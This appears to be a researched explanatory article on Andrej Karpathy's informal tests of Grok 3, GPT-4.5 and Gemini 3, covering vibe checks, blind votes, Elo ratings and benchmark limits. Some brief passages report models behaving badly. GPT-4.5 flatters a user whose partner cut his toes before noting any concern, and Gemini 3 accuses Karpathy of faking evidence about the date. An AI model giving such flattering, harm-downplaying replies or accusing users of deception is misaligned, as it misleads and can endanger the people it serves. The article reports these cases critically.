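# Andrej Karpathy's informal tests of Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and other new AI models in 2025

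## Who Andrej Karpathy is and which models he tested

Andrej Karpathy is an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, ran AI development at the carmaker Tesla, and later became one of the field's most widely followed teachers. During 2025 he tried several new language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, around the time of their release and posted his impressions on the social network X. He spent about two hours with Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ten days later he compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with the older GPT-4o in a public vote, and in November he tried Google's Gemini 3. He called this kind of quick, informal judgment a "vibe check".

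### Career and ties to the developers

Karpathy did his academic research at Stanford, where he started the deep learning course CS231n. He joined OpenAI as a founding member in 2015, directed AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left again in 2024. That July he announced Eureka Labs, a company planning courses in which a human teacher writes the material and an AI assistant guides students through it. In February 2025 he coined the phrase "vibe coding", which means programming by describing what one wants and accepting the model's code unread. By May 2026 nearly 2 million people followed him on X (Roytburg, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of ‘vibe coding,’ defects*). The developers do not seem to have explained publicly why they gave him early access (use of a model at or before its release), but the most likely reason is his standing.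 Axios called him a rare figure with "credibility across research, industry and education" in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), and his opinion of a new model reaches a large technical audience within hours.

Whenever Karpathy had early access to a model, other outsiders did too. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reported his early access to Grok 3. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes him as saying he "played with Gemini 3 yesterday via early access". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) had also used that model for a few days before its launch.

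In 2025 Karpathy worked for none of the companies whose models he tested, but he had worked at OpenAI twice. At Tesla he had reported directly to Musk, whose company xAI made Grok 3, as Daring Fireball (2026) noted. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he had joined Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, xAI and Google, to start a team that uses its model Claude to speed up research on training. Eureka Labs paused its work, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic to supercharge Claude’s pre-training with AI*. In July he removed Anthropic from his profile on X, which led to rumours that he had already left. He denied them on 26 July 2026, according to Yu Lei's *社交媒体删除Anthropic工作简介引发离职猜测，卡帕西回应* (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng. He was not a competitor's employee when he wrote the 2025 assessments, the last of which came six months before he joined Anthropic,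 but he has been one for anything he has written about rival models since.

### How developers train a language model

Much of what Karpathy looked for in these models depends on which stage of training produced it.

**Pretraining** is the first and largest stage. A neural network learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In a July 2024 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy compared this to a closed-book exam on reciting arbitrary passages of the internet from their first few words. To do well, a network has to learn grammar, many facts, and something of how people argue and explain.

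**Training compute** is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pretraining multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. For years the surest way to get a better model was to use more computation in training. Karpathy has recalled that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times larger. The paper on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, changed his mind because it described a system that improved at many practical tasks simply by being made larger. But computation alone doesn't determine quality. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024,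 took about 2.8 million hours of processor time to train, compared with 30.8 million for the Llama model, and Karpathy thought it looked like the stronger of the two.

**Post-training** shapes how the pretrained network behaves. Before this stage, the network continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. Then human raters compare pairs of its answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answers the raters will like, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Post-training strongly influences the tone, length and layout of answers. In August 2024, Karpathy criticized the reward model as "just a vibe check" because it measures whether an answer looks good to people, and an answer can look good without solving the problem.

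**Reasoning models** go through an additional kind of training. The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code, and reinforces the steps that led to correct answers. The model develops habits that look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations or rechecking a doubtful step. It then works at length before answering a question, which makes it slower and usually more expensive to run.

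This helps with problems such as counting the whole numbers from 1 to 500 that are divisible by neither 4 nor 6. There are 125 multiples of 4 and 83 multiples of 6. Taking both counts away from 500 subtracts the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 twice, so they have to be added back once. A hasty solver might multiply 4 by 6, add back the 20 multiples of 24 and get 312. But the numbers divisible by both are the 41 multiples of 12, so the right answer is 333. An ordinary chat model may also write out its steps, but it has been trained much less to check whether 24 was the right number. The extra working helps little with a request for a birthday poem.

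### The field in February 2025

Through 2023 and 2024 the strongest models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes how that had begun to change by February 2025. DeepSeek had released the reasoning model R1, and xAI had reached the front about 19 months after it was incorporated. These models come up most often in Karpathy's posts from that month and in the replies to them.

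| Model | Developer | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | No |
| o1-pro | OpenAI | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Yes |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Only with its "Think" function on |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | No |

OpenAI offered o1-pro, its strongest available reasoning model, through a $200-a-month subscription. Many users preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet for everyday use, even where its scores were lower. xAI launched Grok 3 in a live video stream on 17 February.

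OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February, ten days after Grok 3. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) presented it as the company's largest model, the product of more pretraining compute and data, which was unusual at a time when most of the excitement had moved to reasoning. OpenAI called it its last model without a chain of thought (the written-out working of a reasoning model). The company did not disclose the model's size or training compute, but the price gave some idea of them. Axios's *GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) reported that developers paid 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, and at first only ChatGPT users on the $200 plan could try it. Both Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were relevant to an industry debate about how much developers still gained by making pretrained models bigger.

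All of these models are long out of date. In April 2026 Willison found that a model of GPT-4o's generation was still running ChatGPT's voice mode, and warned readers that it was "much older, much weaker" than what OpenAI sold elsewhere. Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents, programs in which a model writes and runs code over many steps, "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that by late October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon topped a leading benchmark index, only two weeks after the company's previous model. Verdicts from February 2025 are therefore no basis for choosing a model today, but they are still useful for comparing ways of evaluating models.

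### Three ways to judge a model

In a **vibe check**, someone who knows the field gives a model a few problems, reads the answers and forms a view, without a fixed set of questions or a scoring rule. Karpathy described his Grok 3 trial as "a quick vibe check over ~2 hours", in the post that Willison (2025) quoted in *Andrej Karpathy's initial impressions of Grok 3*. An expert can follow up on a strange answer, notice a kind of mistake nobody had thought to test for, and judge things that are hard to score, such as whether a joke is funny. However, the result depends on a few questions and one judge, who knows which model is answering. Models' answers are also partly random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next.

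In a **blind comparison**, people pick the better of two answers to the same question without knowing which model wrote which, so a famous name can't influence their choice. The best-known version in 2025 was Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, a public website that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type any question and vote on answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models.

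The site turns the votes into a ranking with Elo scores, which chess players will know. Every vote counts as a game between two models, and the ratings are numbers chosen so that the gap between any two models matches how often one beats the other. For models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of wins for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model is expected to win 50% of the time against a model with the same rating, and 64% of the time against one rated 100 points lower. Beating a highly rated model raises a rating more than beating a weak one, so two models can be ranked against each other even if they have rarely been compared directly. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change the expected win rates.

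Grok 3 was the first model to score above 1400 on the Arena, and it led every category, but its lead over the next model was about 20 points. Interconnects estimated that this meant winning "something like 51%" of match-ups. The standard formula gives nearly 53%, which is still close to even. No one checks whether the winning answer is true. Interconnects also pointed out that models that rarely refuse a request tend to do better on the Arena, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked lower there than its usefulness would suggest. Karpathy's GPT-4.5 vote was blind too, but he asked only a handful of questions and picked them himself.

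The Arena rankings and Karpathy's own quick tests both rest on what people like when they see it. In December 2024, Karpathy wondered whether DeepSeek-V3 would pass "vibe checks" and gave both the rankings and a few quick tests of his own as examples. Willison likewise called the Arena the go-to place for "vibes-based evaluation". The two methods differ in how many people judge a model, who those people are, and what they know about the model.

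Scores on a **benchmark** with fixed answers don't depend on anyone's preferences. Every model gets the same questions, a program or an answer key marks the answers, and other people can repeat the test. In 2025, developers often quoted scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI reported that on the 2024 contest GPT-4o scored 9.3%, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7% and the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%.

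Benchmarks also have problems. Developers choose which results to publish. xAI published four when it launched Grok 3, while DeepSeek and Google had published ten to twenty for comparable models. Contest problems are also very different from what most people ask a chatbot. And some qualities can't be checked against a correct answer. Karpathy made this point about training in April 2026, when he contrasted code, which can be tested, with writing, which is much harder to judge. The same is true of measurement. This was a particular problem for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI advertised for natural conversation, better writing and a better understanding of what the user wanted.

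### Dates of the assessments

- **17 February 2025:** Grok 3, a hands-on trial of about two hours.
- **27 February 2025:** GPT-4.5, first impressions and the opening of the blind vote against GPT-4o.
- **28 February 2025:** GPT-4.5, the results of the vote and his reaction to them.
- **18 November 2025:** Gemini 3, impressions after a day of early access (the date is from Blockchain.News' *Gemini 3 Early Access Review* (2025)).

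## One expert's hands-on trials: Grok 3 and Gemini 3

Karpathy's post on Grok 3 is a list of small tests, most marked with a tick or a cross. He had already given several of them to other models, so he could say how those models had done. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, reprinted nearly all of the post in *Go Grok Yourself* (2025).

### Reasoning tests

The first test was to program a web page that draws the board of Settlers of Catan, a game played on hexagonal tiles. The page had to number the tiles and include a slider for the number of rings. The slider makes the task harder because a model can't just reproduce the standard 19-tile board. It has to write a rule that places the tiles correctly at any size, such as 7 tiles for one ring around the centre tile, 19 for two rings and 37 for three. Grok 3 succeeded with its Think function on. So did o1-pro, while DeepSeek-R1,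 Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude failed, according to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua's *AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI Andrey Karpaty tested the Grok 3* (2025).

Karpathy calls another of his tests the "Emoji mystery". Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 invisible "variation selectors", which normally tell software which version of a symbol to display. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte, and someone can hide a message by attaching a string of selectors to a smiling face. To recover the message, a model has to notice the invisible characters, turn each one back into a byte and read the bytes as text. Grok 3 failed, even though Karpathy supplied code in the programming language Rust as a strong hint. The most progress he had seen came from DeepSeek-R1, which once decoded part of the message. *Andrej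 Karpathy's First Look at Grok 3!* (Sharma, 2025) lists o1-pro as failing too, though Karpathy's own text doesn't mention o1-pro in describing this test.

Grok 3 solved a few tic-tac-toe boards and showed its reasoning clearly, which many strong models could not do. Karpathy then asked it to invent three "tricky" boards, but it produced nonsense. o1-pro also failed. Inventing a tricky board is harder than solving one because the position has to be legal and unfinished, and the obvious move has to be wrong.

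The most demanding test began with a document. Karpathy uploaded the paper on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. After some easy look-up questions, he asked Grok 3 to estimate the training compute without searching the web. The usual rule of thumb needs the number of parameters and the number of tokens. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, but the paper gives only the size of the training text, 40 gigabytes, and not the number of tokens. Karpathy's own estimate goes like this:

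- 40 gigabytes of plain text is about 40 billion bytes, with one byte for each character.
- A token takes up about 4 bytes, so the text contains about 10 billion tokens.
- Training passed over the text about ten times, so the network processed about 100 billion tokens.
- Each token costs about 6 operations per parameter: 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to adjust the network afterwards.

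100 × 10⁹ tokens × 1.5 × 10⁹ parameters × 6 = 9 × 10²⁰, or about 10²¹ FLOPs

That is about one forty-thousandth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. The multiplication is easy, but a model first has to find some of the numbers in the paper, recognize which ones are missing, and supply those from general knowledge. If it assumed a single pass over the text, its answer would be ten times too low even with correct arithmetic. Plain Grok 3, GPT-4o and o1-pro all failed. Grok 3 with Thinking got it right, and this was the only problem in the post that Grok 3 solved and o1-pro did not.

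Karpathy also asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was still open in February 2025. Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-pro said only that it was a great unsolved problem. Grok 3, like DeepSeek-R1, attempted a proof, and it continued until Karpathy stopped it. He liked that, and wrote "who knows, maybe one day…". But this tests a model's willingness to attempt a hard problem rather than its mathematical ability, and some users would prefer a refusal to pages of failed proof.

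### Web search and familiar weak spots

DeepSearch, Grok 3's web research tool, runs searches, reads what it finds and writes a report. OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity already offered similar tools, both called Deep Research. Karpathy tried six questions from his recent Perplexity searches. DeepSearch did well on four: rumours about an Apple launch, a jump in Palantir's share price, the filming of the third season of *The White Lotus*, and which toothpaste the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson uses. It did badly on questions about the cast of the dating show *Single's Inferno* and the speech-to-text program Simon Willison uses.

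Some links in the reports also led to pages that did not exist, and some claims that Karpathy thought were wrong had no source. DeepSearch rarely cited posts on X unless he asked for them, even though Musk owns X. It also left xAI off a list of major AI labs, The Decoder reported, and OpenAI's tool did the same. Karpathy rated DeepSearch about level with Perplexity's tool and below OpenAI's, which he found more thorough and reliable.

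Other people's comparisons also put OpenAI ahead. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, described a test that gave both tools the same prompts about the development of language models. OpenAI's reports ran to about 5,000 words and Grok's to about 1,000. Both contained invented material, but OpenAI's seemed better organized and more reliable. Roy Watts, a user quoted in *Go Grok Yourself*, asked all three tools for health technology events in New York that March. Grok 3 searched about 110 sources but missed most of the events that the other two found, so he ranked it last, below Perplexity.

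The remaining questions were short ones that chatbots often get wrong. Grok 3 correctly counted three r's in "strawberry" but found only three L's in "LOLLAPALOOZA", which has four. It also answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. With Thinking on, it got both right. Even without Thinking, it solved a puzzle that asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The answer is one, because Sally is one of the two sisters. GPT-4o answered two.

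Thinking gave no such help with matters of taste and judgement. Karpathy saw no obvious improvement in the model's jokes. When he asked whether misgendering someone could be justified if it saved a million people from dying, he got a page-long essay that basically avoided the question. He also gave Grok 3 Willison's well-known test of drawing a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code. Karpathy marked the result as a failure, but Willison thought Grok 3's pelicans were "pretty good" and only slightly preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. It's hard to say either was mistaken, since the test has no rule for what counts as a pass.

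### The verdict and how much weight it can bear

Karpathy concluded that Grok 3 with Thinking was at about the level of o1-pro and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. He called this "quite incredible" for a team that he said had started from scratch about a year earlier, although xAI was closer to 19 months old. He cautioned that he had spent only about two hours with the model, that the same question can produce a different answer on another attempt, and that "we need actual, real evaluations to look at".

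Those cautions matter because the comparison with o1-pro rests on very few questions. Grok 3 and o1-pro both drew the Catan board and failed to invent tricky tic-tac-toe boards, but only Grok 3 estimated GPT-2's training compute. Compared with DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 did better on the Catan board and slightly worse on the emoji test. These results are decent evidence that Grok 3 was among the leading reasoning models of the time, since several strong models failed the same tests.

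Karpathy's trial is much weaker evidence about the order within that group. Suppose two models each solve a certain kind of problem 70% of the time. If each gets one attempt, there is a 42% chance that one will succeed and the other fail (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and the tester will see a difference that isn't real. It takes roughly 300 problems per model to reliably distinguish a 70% success rate from an 80% one. So the trial supports placing Grok 3 "around o1-pro", but "slightly better than DeepSeek-R1" is closer to an informed guess.

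Establishing a specific failure takes less evidence. One invented link is enough to show that DeepSearch sometimes invents links, though not how often. Readers of the post could also learn to turn Thinking on before asking Grok 3 to compare two decimals.

Karpathy ended by saying he would add Grok 3 to his "LLM council", his name for the several models he consults. Someone who works this way only needs to know whether a model's answers are worth reading alongside the others, not which of two close rivals is ahead.

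### How others used the post

Willison called the post "the most detailed analysis I've seen so far". Little other information was available that day. xAI had not published a model card (a document describing a model and its testing), and programmers could not yet connect their own software to Grok 3. In a poll Mowshowitz ran on X, the vast majority of respondents had not used Grok 3. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, found Karpathy's summary close to his own view, but thought it might slightly oversell the model.

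Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, used the same Karpathy post to support a much less enthusiastic view of Grok 3. In *Grok 3 Hot Take*, he called the launch a "formulaic carbon copy" of earlier demonstrations, with no major leap forward. In a later update, he said Karpathy's conclusions were in many ways like his own: Grok 3 was a contender, but it was not AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) and not far ahead of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model not yet fully released. Marcus took the first point from Karpathy's post, which doesn't discuss AGI or o3, and added the other two comparisons himself. Mowshowitz remarked that the two men's views were technically compatible but had very different "vibes".

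The Decoder wrote in its headline that Grok 3 "wins praise from OpenAI founder". Anyone who read only that could easily think someone still at OpenAI was praising a competitor, but Karpathy had left the year before. The article described DeepSearch's faults but left out the two-hour limit and the warning about random variation. It also listed the GPT-2 estimate among abilities previously limited to o1-pro, although o1-pro had failed that test. Sharma recorded the estimate as a success for Grok 3 without mentioning that the model failed with Thinking off. dev.ua kept Karpathy's caveats, but its English version has him asking why Palantir's shares were falling, when he had asked why they were surging.

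People could use the post to support such different stories because its main finding was that Grok 3 was about level with the best available models. That was good news for anyone who had expected xAI to trail behind, but a letdown for anyone who had heard Musk promise the smartest AI ever. TBPN Digest used it as evidence that xAI had a strong model but a weaker product than OpenAI.

The user reports that Mowshowitz collected were also mixed. The programmer Victor Taelin called Grok 3 "the new king" and challenged others to find another model that could solve a problem it had solved. Kaden Bilyeu found it hopeless at everything he tried, but he did not yet have access to Thinking. The user xjdr thought it was frontier quality but less useful than DeepSeek-R1 or o1-pro for most of his work. In Mowshowitz's judgment, the typical opinion was that it was a very good model but mostly not the best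 tool for the job. Respondents to a poll put it slightly below the state of the art. Overall, users rated it a little lower than Karpathy had, which fits Lambert's suspicion.

Some of this disagreement probably arose because people were testing different things. Karpathy's own results changed when he turned Thinking on. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported that he made a similar point about AI in general in April 2026. He said some people had tried only the free version of ChatGPT or its voice mode and formed an opinion from its silly mistakes, while others were using the newest models inside capable programming tools.

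### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Karpathy's note on Gemini 3, nine months later, has no list of tests and opens with a warning about public benchmarks. A developer can raise a model's score by training it on material that closely resembles the test questions, without using the questions themselves. Software can help by representing each document as a point in a mathematical space, where similar documents lie close together, so that the developer can gather or write text that lies near the test questions. The model gets better at the test, but not necessarily at anything else. Karpathy thought developers were under strong pressure to do this because "everyone else is doing it". He gave no evidence for that and did not single out Google.

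Karpathy advised people to talk to the model and its rivals, using a different one every day. He had a positive early impression of Gemini 3's personality, writing, humour and programming, and called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM". He also said he was waiting for results from private evaluations, which people and organizations build and keep unpublished so that developers can't train for them. This verdict is about as precise as his verdict on Grok 3, but harder to check, because he gave no prompts and did not say how any rival had performed.

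Karpathy described only one episode in detail, a failure in which Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it news articles, pictures and Google image results, it replied that they were fakes, citing small details in the thumbnails as signs of AI generation, and accused him of using AI to trick it. He then realized that he had forgotten to switch on the Google Search tool. Once he did, the model looked up the date and acknowledged that he had been right.

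The exchange comes from Karpathy's own account of one conversation, and he suspected that he had an early version with outdated background instructions. But outdated instructions can't be the whole explanation. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, found that Gemini 3 treated her reporting on current events as fiction set in the future, although its instructions gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. Another user reported that it sometimes doubted the date even after searching the web. Karpathy had found a recurring fault that an ordinary set of test questions might well have missed. He wrote that unplanned moments like this give the best sense of "model smell", or a model's general character. They don't show how common a fault is, though, and his amusing story gave little hint that switching on search would not always fix this one.

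### Remarks on Claude as an Anthropic employee

In June 2026 Karpathy praised Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, as a "major-version-bump-deserving step change forward". Rhodes, in *Claude Fable 5 Is the Real Deal*, took this seriously because Karpathy is "almost never that effusive". But after two hours with Grok 3, Karpathy had called xAI's progress "quite incredible" and "unprecedented". He had also joined Anthropic three weeks before praising Fable 5. His praise may be sincere, but it deserves less weight than his view of Grok 3 or Gemini 3 because he was judging his own company's product.

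Some of what he wrote was about his own work, on which he is a more reliable source. Willison (2026) quoted him on 9 June as saying that his demand for software was "growing substantially" now that a model could supply it on request. He mentioned small apps for a single project, visual explanations and much larger sets of tests for existing code. He linked this to the Jevons paradox, the economic idea that making something cheaper to use can increase its total consumption.

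Later in 2026 he gave another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, a paragraph from *The Lord of the Rings* and asked for an animated 3D scene that runs in a web browser. The model worked for about two hours and wrote 5,500 lines of code for roughly $10, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*. It could check its work only through screenshots, not video, which led to errors in the scene. Karpathy wanted a harder test because models had nearly mastered the pelican drawing that he had marked as a failure for Grok 3. The new test was still a vibe check, but this time he published the code so that others could run the scene and judge it themselves.

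## Blind votes: GPT-4.5 against GPT-4o

Karpathy asked his followers on X to judge GPT-4.5. He had used the model for a few days before its release and thought it slightly better than its predecessor at almost everything, but he struggled to find individual answers that clearly showed the difference. He expected no progress in mathematics or code, because GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. He was more interested in qualities such as humour and creativity, which can't be scored against an answer key. So he set up a small blind comparison, which he named "LM Arena Lite" after Chatbot Arena.

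### How the vote worked

Karpathy explained the design in his launch-day post, reprinted in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*. He gave both models five "funny/amusing" prompts that called for comic and creative writing, including a roast, stand-up comedy and poetry. X does not allow an image and a poll in the same post, so one post showed a prompt with two unlabelled answers, A and B, and the next let people vote for the better one. He promised to reveal which model was which after eight hours.

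The older model in the vote was almost certainly GPT-4o, the version ChatGPT users had at the time, although Karpathy called it "GPT4", which could also mean the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, and the review *GPT4.5* both name GPT-4o. OpenAI had put a lot of post-training work into GPT-4o, so the amount of pretraining was only one of the differences between the two models.

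Hiding the models' names removed the most obvious source of bias, though some smaller ones remained. Voters had to pick A or B even if they thought the answers equally good, and they could read other people's replies before voting. Some people also prefer whichever answer they read first. Karpathy varied the order between questions, but he showed each pair in only one order, so this preference could still have changed a close result.

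### The result

GPT-4.5 won the first question and lost the other four. It received 56% of the votes on the first, 43% on the second and 35% on the third, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* (2025). The site mostly covers cryptocurrency, but its numbers are consistent with TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), which also reports a single win for GPT-4.5 and a loss of about two to one on another question.

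Karpathy, who had preferred GPT-4.5's answer all five times, wrote that he "didn't super expect the results". AI News' *not much happened today* (2025) summarized his post as suggesting that GPT-4.5 had a deeper charm, creativity and humour that might appeal to "high-taste testers". This half-joking label from the GPT-4.5 launch referred to people said to notice quality in writing that most users miss. TBPN Digest gives a punchier roast and more sophisticated rhyme schemes as examples of what he noticed.

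A simpler difference between Karpathy and the voters is that he knew which model had written each answer, because he had prepared the pairs. By his own account, he had also been looking forward to this release for about two years. Someone in that position can easily find an odd line inventive only because the new model wrote it. His preference for GPT-4.5 in all five pairs may still have been right, but it was not a blind result. Someone guessing blind would pick GPT-4.5 all five times with a probability of only 1 in 32, so the same result in a blind test would have been decent evidence that he was noticing something real.

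### The dispute over taste

Some people blamed the result on the voters. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said that ranking models by writing quality requires the ability to recognize good writing, which many people lack. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems "so stark and obvious" that the vote shocked him. He recalled research in which people preferred GPT-4's poetry to that of great human poets. That research is a good reason not to judge poetry by popular vote alone, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 wrote the better poem.

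Others rejected this reading. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, said the reason was awkwardness, not high taste, though AI News' one-line paraphrase doesn't specify what he found awkward. The X user abacaj argued that if GPT-4.5 was only a "high taste" model, OpenAI was "blowing investor money". Teknium, another user, wrote that Karpathy "must have some high, or low, taste people testing here".

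Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, judged the pairs himself without trying to guess which answers came from GPT-4.5. He agreed with the majority on four of the five questions and chose GPT-4o three times. Each of those times, he thought both answers were bad and picked the one he found slightly less awful. He also asked Claude which model had written each answer, which one the public had preferred and which was better, and its replies were "pretty random". Mowshowitz called this a "super disappointing result", though he liked GPT-4.5 and thought it had excellent taste in general.

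A commenter on his review argued that someone who didn't know the context would mostly notice how similar the two responses in each pair were. In the commenter's view, both comedy routines were unfunny, both poems were childish or didn't scan, and they were bad in basically the same way. When GPT-3 and GPT-4 came out, people quickly found examples of the new model doing something the old one clearly could not, and nobody needed taste to see the difference. The commenter therefore took the talk of taste as an accidental admission that GPT-4.5 was not much better.

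Another reader of the review had changed their mind in the opposite direction, switching from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 after looking more closely. This reader thought the clearest examples of GPT-4.5's better writing were in threads that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had posted in connection with the vote. The switch fits the idea that the newer model's strengths take careful reading to notice. But by then the reader knew which model was which and had read an argument for one of them, so persuasion could also explain the change.

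The idea of taste becomes circular if the only evidence that someone has it is that they prefer GPT-4.5. One X user, JustInEchoes, defined high-taste people as those "who can discern the differences between 4.5 and 4", and called the idea arrogant. By that definition, no vote could count against the model, because anyone who voted the other way would lack taste. Mowshowitz saw the same danger but still thought taste was real and important.

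A researcher could test taste without this problem by recruiting judges for a reason unrelated to AI, such as years of work as a magazine editor or a comedian, and showing them unlabelled pairs of answers to many prompts. Two judges who choose at random will agree half the time. If the editors agreed on 75% of the pairs and ordinary users on only 55%, the editors would probably be responding to something that most users miss. They might still prefer GPT-4o, in which case taste would be real but would not favour the newer model. Karpathy's vote could not show any of this because polls on X are anonymous, so he could not count experienced readers' votes separately.

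Even people with a trained eye disagreed about GPT-4.5. AI News reported that Karpathy, after going through many models' attempts at humour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, the funniest. The video review *GPT 4.5 - not so much wow* also preferred Claude, both for creative writing and for emotional intelligence. In one test the reviewer posed as a newlywed whose wife "playfully" used scissors to draw blood from his toes while he slept, and asked for help understanding American humour. GPT-4.5 began by praising him for embracing his partner's humour and culture, and only later said that the scissors could be concerning. Claude addressed the harm at once. The reviewer knew which model was answering, so this was another informal test, but it illustrates a problem for any vote on style, because an answer can be warm and pleasant to read and still be bad advice.

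### What five prompts can show

The vote involved many people but only five prompts. The number of voters, not the number of prompts, determines how precisely each poll measures opinion about one pair of answers. About 270 votes are enough to tell a 56% preference from an even split with 95% confidence, and about 200 are enough for 43%. If Karpathy's polls drew at least that many votes, chance in who voted is not a good explanation for those results.

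More voters, however, can't reveal how the models would do on other prompts. Suppose the two models are equally good, so that each prompt is like a coin flip. Five flips have 32 equally likely outcomes. In one of them GPT-4.5 loses every time, and in five it loses exactly four times, so the chance of losing at least four is

(1 + 5) / 32 ≈ 19%

If the two models were equally good, GPT-4.5 would still do this badly in almost 20% of such five-question polls, even if a million people voted on every question. One win in five is compatible with GPT-4.5 winning anywhere from about 1% to 72% of all such prompts. It would take roughly 400 prompts to reliably distinguish a model that wins 57% of the time from one that wins half the time.

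Karpathy chose the five prompts himself, and according to the video review, they were examples on which he thought GPT-4.5 had done better. If so, the selection favoured GPT-4.5, which makes its defeat more surprising. All five were requests for amusing writing, so the votes are weak evidence of how well the model would explain something clearly or help with a difficult email. Each model also gave only one answer per prompt, and a second attempt might have been funnier.

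The voters were people who saw Karpathy's posts on X and were interested enough to read ten short pieces of machine-written comedy and verse, so they were also not a random sample of chatbot users. They probably know more about AI than most users do, though that doesn't make them better judges of poetry.

### Larger comparisons

OpenAI had run its own comparison before the launch. It reported that its testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 63.2% of queries in one category and on 56.8% and 57.0% in the other two. The podcast host Nathan Labenz identified the highest figure as the one for professional queries. By the Elo formula, 63.2% corresponds to a lead of about 94 rating points and 57% to about 49.

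Labenz warned against dismissing these numbers, since the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70% to 30%. Mowshowitz thought they showed a subtle improvement, and wished testers could have answered "about the same". Without that option, people who see no difference have to guess, which pulls the result towards 50%. If 40% of the choices were guesses and split evenly, an overall score of 57% would mean GPT-4.5 won about 62% of the rest.

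An example in OpenAI's announcement suggests what people might have been choosing between. A user writes that they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 offers a few sentences of sympathy and asks whether they want to talk about it or be distracted. GPT-4o gives a numbered list of six suggestions, starting with working out what went wrong. Many people would prefer the first answer, but someone who has to retake the test next week might well want the list.

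OpenAI's figures and Karpathy's vote can be reconciled. If GPT-4.5 had a 57% chance of winning the vote on any given prompt, it would still lose at least four out of five about 11% of the time. If GPT-4o were the better model and won 60% of prompts, the chance would be 34%. Karpathy's result is therefore about three times as likely in the second case, which is some evidence against GPT-4.5's comic writing but not enough to dismiss a much larger comparison. However, OpenAI ran that comparison on its own product, and its announcement didn't include the number of testers or whether they knew which model was which.

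Chatbot Arena was independent of OpenAI, and its visitors typed their own questions. Labenz calculated that if the 63% figure carried over to the Arena, GPT-4.5 would take first place by about 75 points. It reached the top in early March 2025, but roughly level with Grok 3. The Arena results therefore supported OpenAI's claim that people tended to prefer GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, but did not show the large lead suggested by the best of OpenAI's three figures.

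That August, another public blind test compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, which had just replaced it in ChatGPT. Many users had protested that they wanted GPT-4o back, and an anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two models' answers without seeing the names. Users often preferred GPT-5, and their choices did not always match their stated preferences, according to First AI Movers' *GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* (2025). This suggests that part of the attachment to GPT-4o came from knowing that it was GPT-4o. But the visitors who chose GPT-5 may not have been the people who had protested, so the result doesn't show that the protesters were mistaken.

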